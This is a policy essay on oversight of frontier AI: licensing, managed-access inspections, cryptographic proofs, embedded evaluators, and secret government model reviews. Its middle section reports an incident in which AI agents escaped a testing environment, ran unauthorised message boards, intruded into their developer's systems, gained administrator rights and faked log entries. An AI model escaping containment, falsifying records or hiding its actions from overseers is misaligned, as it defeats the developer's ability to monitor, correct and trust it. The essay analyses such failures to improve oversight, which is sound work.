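A licence that applied only to release would have come too late, because the attack took place during internal testing. Mark and Scher's proposed licence for training would have applied earlier. OpenAI would have had to explain how it would contain the models, and an authority could have refused permission or set conditions. But the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, so a reviewer who read the plans would have thought the environment was isolated, just as OpenAI did.

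Conditions on the licence might have helped more than the review itself. An authority could have required live monitoring, a second barrier between the agents and the internet, and a halt to testing after any sign of escape. If the attorneys general are right about the disconnected monitors, an on-site inspector could probably have found them without much expertise in AI.

Senator Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress when he said this, so he had reasons to defend the bill. The bill's annual outside audits would have helped only if one had examined the testing environment at the right time. Its shutdown switch would have been of little use during the attack, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to shut down.

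In biology, reviewing research before it starts can give officials earlier notice, but it can also miss some projects. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) recall in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* that, in the bird flu dispute, the papers were ready for publication before government officials fully knew the results. American policy then put more weight on identifying risky projects at the outset. Later, a Canadian team recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. The university's biosafety committee reviewed the work beforehand and the team consulted federal officials, so the authorities knew about it in good time. But DiEuliis and Gronvall note that American policy might not have covered the same project, because horsepox was not a regulated pathogen.

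Licensing could also increase the number of dangerous tests. An authority that wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack will ask the developer to test it, probably with the filters off, since filters can hide what the model can do. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop such tests until it could run them safely. A halt removes the immediate danger, but a long one would leave both the company and the government unsure what the models can do.

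A legislature could impose most of the useful conditions without a licence. It could legally require isolation and live monitoring but let developers start testing without permission, much as OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would do for monitoring. The developer would then decide whether its precautions were good enough, and outsiders might not check them until after an escape. A licence would require an outside check before testing began, but that check would have to include inspecting the equipment to improve on the paperwork OpenAI could have submitted in June.

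## Can research be checked without being published?

Many proposals try to settle the conflict between disclosure and secrecy by letting a few trusted people see what they need and share their conclusion, but not the evidence, with everyone else. An inspector who examined OpenAI's test equipment, for example, would not have had to publish how it worked. The reliability of such a check is limited by what the inspectors can see and what they are free to say.

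| Method | What the checker sees | What the public learns | What stays protected | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Documents the company wrote | That the company filed, perhaps with a summary | The full documents | The company leaves something out, or officials don't understand what they read |
| Third-party audit | Records, systems and staff relevant to a particular claim | The auditor's opinion | Most of the evidence | The auditor depends on the company, or the question is too narrow |
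| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and daily work over weeks or months | Reports, after redaction | Agreed categories, such as customer data | Staff are afraid to talk, or redactions remove the evidence |
| Inspection with managed access | The site, with sensitive items covered | Whatever governments release of the findings | Anything unrelated to the suspected breach | The site hides the evidence first |
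| Technical proof | The result of an agreed computation | That a stated fact is true | Data, model weights or test questions | The fact is true but beside the point |

Confidential filing is the cheapest method, but officials learn only what the company wrote down. An auditor can check the documents against the company's records, though an "audit" can range from an afternoon of reading to months of examining the training code. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has tried to define the term more precisely. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the institute defines four levels of assurance in its framework and argues that credible audits depend on deep access.

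An outsider can also review a company's own safety argument and publicly disagree with it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the argument along with some unpublished material and announced that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. But because the company chooses the evidence, a reviewer can find gaps in the argument more easily than facts the company left out.

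### Managed access at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most carefully worked-out rules for inspecting sites that hold secrets. Inspectors need access because equipment that makes pesticides can also make ingredients for nerve agents, but they may see methods that are valuable to a company's rivals. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The host can't refuse, although the treaty's Executive Council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

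The host can, however, negotiate how much the inspectors see. Under the treaty's rules on managed access, it may:

- remove sensitive papers and log off computers;
- cover equipment and displays;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products of their breakdown, are present;
- have the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
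- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

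Suppose a plant makes a pesticide with a secret catalyst, and another country suspects the plant of making a nerve agent. The managers lock away the recipe and cover the panel that displays the reactor's temperature. The inspectors take a sample from the reactor and compare it only with a library of listed chemicals. They learn that no listed chemical is present without learning anything about the catalyst.

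Random selection protects more of the site but weakens the check. If inspectors may choose five of 20 buildings and only one contains evidence, they have a 25% chance of entering it. If four contain evidence, the chance of entering at least one of them is about 72%.

The treaty also limits the host's control over the report. The host sees a draft and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the treaty organisation's staff decide which changes to accept. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, so a government that obstructs the inspectors can expect the other members to learn of it.

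No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, although the organisation has carried out thousands of routine inspections of declared industrial plants. The host can also wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Chemical traces may survive that long, and inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, but an AI company could delete a file in seconds.

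Managed access works for chemicals because inspectors can usually answer their question without learning the company's secrets. For example, they can find out whether a nerve agent is present without learning how the plant makes pesticide. Someone inspecting an AI company to find out why a model misbehaved may need the training data and methods, which are the secrets the company most wants to protect. Managed access would suit simpler questions about AI, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet or whether someone has switched off the monitoring.

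### Proving a fact without showing the data

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in an inspector. The simplest method is a commitment. Before training a model, a developer takes a document *d*, such as its list of danger thresholds, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes

h = H(d, r),

where H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from h to the document. If the developer later gives d and r to an auditor, the auditor can repeat the calculation and confirm that the developer hasn't changed the thresholds since. This would give AI the main benefit of registering clinical trials in advance, without making the thresholds public.

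Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. An evaluator supplies secret test questions, a developer supplies a secret model, and both learn the score. MINT Lab describes a trial with a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote of a similar arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies. Hiding the questions also keeps a developer from training its model on them.

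A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, the developer could prove that a model with a particular hash got a particular score on a test. For large models, producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the test.

These methods prove only narrow facts. The score may be genuine but the test too easy, or the company may have a second, more dangerous model that it never submitted. Someone still has to check that the hash belongs to the model that employees or customers are using. Cryptography also can't explain an accident that nobody predicted, because there is no agreed computation to run. After the Hugging Face attack, people had to read the records.

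### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated that attack inside OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, its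 planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour.

The visit was supposed to last two days, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, as well as about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

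The second return visit, which was the last, made a large difference. Before it, the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A random sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that occurred in 1% of the records, but that calculation doesn't apply to a sample the company selects. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

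They still could not verify several things:

- OpenAI stated that the records were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction but had to take its word.
- The agents had gained administrator rights over the message board's system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.
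- Most of the records were missing a little of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that agents had faked.
- The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents that made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general account of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The front page says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the text notes it.

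The investigators admit that a subtler pressure affected their decisions in drafting and editing. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They stand by their findings, and the report revealed far more than state officials had learned through SB 53. But readers can't tell what investigators who depended less on companies' cooperation would have written.

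According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had proposed a larger inquiry that would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned repairs would work, which could take weeks or months. One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that American crash investigators have, and thought the law should compel them to do so after a serious enough incident.

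### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman spoke of "employee-like access".

The idea reached the White House on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports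 and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord leaves the terms of the audit almost entirely open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet and develop standards themselves. Each company's auditor reports to that company's board, and the accord contains no promise that the public will see the result.

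The companies soon tried to narrow the September pledges. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

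Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

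These terms are much better than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation, but so far they apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms:

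| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
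| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI presents these agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo can freely interview only staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that other employees are the people who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

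None of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A public audit of that question would be the most useful to officials, because SB 53 binds developers to their published rules.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Both companies' schemes let the developer choose its own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if no one asks it to be.

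METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Its team used about $400,000 worth during the six days at OpenAI. This free use isn't income, but the team could not have analysed the records without it.

Anthropic's other choice, Faculty, has closer business ties to it. Faculty, which is to be an embedded evaluator, is the AI business of Accenture, a consulting company whose work Anthropic will fund directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't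 have other significant business with the developers they assess.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and randomly rechecked their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

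A state could copy much of this for AI. New York already charges developers for the cost of oversight and could pay auditors from the same kind of levy. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because few organisations have the skills to audit AI. Rechecking their work would also be harder because there is no standard instrument for measuring a model's danger, as there is for a factory's smoke.

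### Leaks and silence

An evaluator who works at two rival developers could reveal one's secrets to the other, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic cites this risk as its reason for not sharing the design of its models with METR, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the team embedded there. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to sealed off within the organisation, so that few people know enough to leak much.

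The companies have discussed stricter measures. One is to have their own employees watch the evaluators work, which would make it difficult for an employee to tell an evaluator anything the company would not want known. Another is to bar evaluators from serving two developers at once, which would shrink the already small pool of auditors and make them harder to assign at random.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, their former colleagues may now be unsure what they can safely say. SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't mention evaluators, but a legislature could add them.

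Confidentiality terms can also keep a finding from the public altogether. METR's staff did their early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under agreements that gave them no right to disclose what they found, and METR later asked people not to call those tests audits. Reuters reports that contracts still in use can forbid evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

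Apollo's agreement also contains a partial remedy. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR contains a similar right to complain. These rights discourage abuse, but the company still decides what to redact. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, someone other than the inspected party makes that decision, and an AI law could assign it to a regulator or a judge who reads the full text. The law could also require the evaluator to send officials an unredacted copy, so that a dispute over publication wouldn't delay a response to the danger.

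### A conclusion nobody outside can test

METR's report of 5 November still gave conclusions after Anthropic redacted it. METR's staff had studied internal data at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, in a project separate from the embedded team. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and that METR admitted the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

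Anthropic's reason for the redactions combined trade secrecy with an information hazard. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge it without reading the missing passages to see whether a rival could use them.

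This matters more because METR's own researchers disagreed about how to read the data. In such a case, other experts would normally look at the evidence and take sides. Even with full access, evaluators can misinterpret a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

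Better reporting would help readers judge a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, under which a developer would explain what each test measures, how it ran the test and how the results affected its decisions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, has similar aims and adds that other evaluators should be able to repeat the test where feasible. A developer could meet much of such a standard without publishing any dangerous questions.

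When even the method is secret, a second team could read the same unredacted file and publish only whether it agrees and how confident it is. The public would then know whether the estimate of a doubled pace held up under adversarial review, without learning more about Anthropic's methods. However, more people would know the secrets, and Anthropic would have to agree to give the team access unless a law required it.

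## Who oversees secret reviews and classified research?

A legislature can require a company that hides an evaluator's evidence to show officials the full text. But when the secret belongs to the government, outsiders usually have to rely on other parts of the same government to examine it. Biology has had this problem for decades, because some research on defence against biological weapons is classified. The problem arose in AI policy in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

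### The order and its unpublished framework

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified cyber tests and design a voluntary framework for early access. The tests help the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are covered.

A developer can ask whether the framework covers a model it is still developing. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. These might be banks or hospitals that want to find their own security flaws before attackers do. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners get the model, though commentators often describe the 30 days as a delay before public release.

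The order makes the benchmarking classified, but its text does not require the framework to be secret, so withholding it was a separate decision. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the agencies had met their deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

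Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what triggers one.

The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue under the order, though it might have a claim under a contract or trade secret law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money, and that collecting sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

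### The restrictions of June 2026

The government restricted two companies' models before the framework was finished.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, at the government's request |
| About 1 July | The shutdown of Anthropic's models ends after 19 days |
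| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the framework |
| 13 October | The framework remains unpublished |
| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates for carrying out the White House accord |

The export controls barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two models, even inside the United States. In practice the whole public lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. Companies that had built products on the models were cut off without warning. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision resulted from a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's own AI testers had apparently examined the model days earlier, but their findings seem to have had little effect.

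OpenAI's case was less formal. The company announced that the government had asked it to begin with a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who those partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general availability.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step creates such a system, but argues that one now exists because officials decide what standards a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can. Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls that its author called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it, before either restriction.

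The administration's best defence is that the text of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this clause as ruling out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, but argues that the benchmark could support mandatory review later. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the launch of the White House accord in September. The restrictions on Anthropic rested on existing export powers. They applied to two named models after one had reached the public, which makes them more like a product recall than a licence.

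The government also did not stop anyone from doing research. Both companies trained their models and used them internally without asking permission. If a licence must let an outsider stop work before it starts, this one covers only release at most.

For the release of GPT-5.6, however, the charge is fair. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request, but it had seen a competitor's models disappear two weeks earlier, which made the request close to an order. Altman's reaction suggests that the company did not want the delay, and the wider launch came after the government agreed to it. This one case does not prove that every later release needed approval, and outsiders cannot judge how the framework has worked since August.

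An openly declared licensing authority would probably have to give developers more protections than this arrangement does, such as the safeguards Mark and Scher recommend. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria to meet. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes this as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rules.

Discretion is a particular concern here because the Defense Department had already been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them. But without published criteria, outsiders can't distinguish a security decision from retaliation. The think tank also imagines officials choosing one political party's national committee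 as a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other.

### The testing centre stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had been the main federal body that tested AI models and published the results. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times reprinted the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and praised Cairncross's work.

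The halt has lasted much longer than the 60 days agencies had to develop the framework. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre still wasn't publishing its research in November. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people thought this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared political pressure on its findings.

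Companies still publish their own test results, but readers no longer have an independent federal assessment to compare them with. Britain's AI Security Institute partly fills the gap. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered but none that the American centre had.

In September, however, the White House reportedly asked both companies not to give the British institute certain new models until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior American official, who explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies had not cut the institute off completely, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But if foreign testers have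 to wait for American ones, their results may come too late to affect a release.

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. By then, Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to advise the president, and that its charter proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

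On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee review at each company by 31 January 2027. The accord is now more concrete, but the auditors will check the companies, and nobody gained a new right to check the government's reviews.

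### Classified biodefence

A government that keeps its biodefence research secret is asking others to trust its own view of where defence ends.

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times described three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The Defense Department had assembled a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy. Defence intelligence officials were planning to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered. The tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous germs, and officials said all three were defensive.

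The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets countries keep germs and toxins for protective purposes, but its ban on equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes or in war has no such exception. This raised the question of whether the copied bomb was legal, and some officials had reportedly doubted that it was. People inside the government settled the question, and the public learned about it only from journalists.

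The Department of Homeland Security later set up a group to check whether its biodefence projects comply with the convention. Unlike outside critics, the group's members can read classified plans and stop a problem early. But they work for the department whose projects they review. The group is like a company's internal audit team, without the external auditor that the White House accord at least requires.

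### The closed review of pathogen research

Oversight of unclassified research can also be secret. Under the 2017 policy on experiments that might create pandemic pathogens, a federal panel reviewed proposals, but the Department of Health and Human Services did not publish the reviews or name the reviewers. In February 2019 the journal *Science* revealed that the panel had approved two projects to alter bird flu viruses, one in Ron Fouchier's laboratory and one in Yoshihiro Kawaoka's.

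The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby objected in the Washington Post that the government was funding dangerous experiments it didn't want people to know about. They thought a decision that could affect the whole world needed a public explanation of the risks and benefits. Officials answered that grant proposals contain confidential information and that reviewers need to speak freely.

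Both reasons are respectable, but they don't require complete secrecy. A panel can keep its discussions private, as grant reviewers commonly do, and still publish its conclusion, the conditions it imposed and the expertise of its members. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, similarly recommended that the department share non-sensitive information about who took part in the reviews and how they applied the criteria.

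The panel was still more transparent than the AI framework, because the government had published the policy the panel applied. A virologist could read the definition of a covered pathogen and the criteria for approval, and critics could argue that they were too narrow. AI developers outside the preview can't read the framework's corresponding definition or criteria.

### Declarations without inspectors

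The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged annual declarations, called confidence-building measures. Each country is supposed to describe its high-security laboratories, its biodefence programme, its vaccine factories and any unusual outbreaks of disease. The declarations are politically rather than legally binding, and in recent years only a little more than half of the members have filed them. Some governments, including the United States, publish theirs, while others share them only with fellow members.

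Nobody has the job of verifying the declarations. A small support office in Geneva collects them, but it can't visit a laboratory or demand a missing entry. The United States, for example, filed regularly, but its declarations had not mentioned the secret projects of 2001.

The protocol that Washington blocked in July 2001 had been under negotiation since 1995. It would have made declarations compulsory and added random visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits, and the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, wanted to protect commercial and defence secrets. He also argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. That objection was serious, and it applies even more strongly to the voluntary declarations.

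The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors became a problem in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Washington and Kyiv denied it and said the laboratories did public health research. The convention's members held a formal meeting that summer and autumn but didn't reach agreement. Russia then asked the United Nations Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it, while three council members voted against and ten abstained. Most governments found the accusation unconvincing, but the convention had no standing body with the access and authority to examine the laboratories and report to all its members.

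### Who can demand an answer

A few institutions can look at secret work on the public's behalf.

| Overseer | What it can compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena; changes through funding and legislation | Usually needs the majority's support; the executive can resist; members can't freely publish what they learn |
| Inspector general | An agency's records; documents from companies, by subpoena | Can recommend changes but not order them; some department heads can halt a national security inquiry |
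| Cleared outside reviewers | Only what a statute or the agency allows | The agency may choose them, limit their questions or stop inviting them |
| Court | Disclosure of unlawfully withheld records; an end to an unlawful restriction | Someone has to sue; judges tend to defer on national security |

Congress has the most formal power of these overseers. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain, in an unclassified letter with a classified annex if necessary, its policy on restricting AI models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted a reply within 30 days. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still pressing the White House about the framework on 6 October. Individual senators can ask questions, but they need a committee to issue a subpoena,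 and Republicans then controlled the Senate.

The law requires intelligence agencies to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" about their activities. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but testing a commercial model might not count as an intelligence activity, and much of the framework belongs to the Treasury and other departments. Congress could settle this by writing a reporting duty into the budget, since the order depends on existing funds.

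A congressional committee can change policy in private even if what it learns stays secret. The Constitution also protects what members say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into the official record. Such disclosures are rare because a member who reveals secrets can lose access to other secrets and face discipline from colleagues.

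An inspector general could answer a narrower question, such as whether officials applied the same standard to Anthropic as to OpenAI. The NSA and the departments involved all have one. Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, an inspector general can read the agency's files without waiting for the agency to choose them. The secretaries of defence, the Treasury and homeland security can stop certain national security inquiries by their inspectors general, but must tell Congress when they do. Inspectors general also have less job security than they did. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

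Cleared outsiders can bring technical skill that most committees lack, but their powers vary widely. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a legal right to agency records, but its work is limited to counterterrorism. The biosecurity advisory board that considered the bird flu papers could hear a classified briefing but could not demand intelligence. An agency that invites its own panel can end the invitation after an unwelcome report. To oversee the AI reviews, Congress could instead give a small panel the right to see the NSA's tests and results, and require it to state publicly whether that evidence supported the decisions.

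Courts can read classified documents in private. Someone who requested the AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act could argue that an agency may not apply "secret law", meaning rules it follows but won't publish. Judges have accepted versions of this argument for unclassified policies. But a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, so it might be better to request a copy from the Treasury or Commerce Department.

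A developer would have limited grounds to challenge a ban in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and arguments that officials exceeded their powers. In September 2026, senators discussed a clearer procedure that would let companies go to federal court when the government blocks a model it considers unsafe, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But the same part of the measure would have blocked states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, and Trump suggested that existing powers were enough.

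### Deeks and the double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks, who worked on national security law in the Biden White House, explains why a clearance may no longer be enough for oversight. She describes military and intelligence agencies as one black box, because the public can't see what they do. AI is a second box inside it, because even the officials who use a system may not know why it produced a particular result. A committee can use a subpoena to find out what an agency did and still find that nobody there can explain the AI's result.

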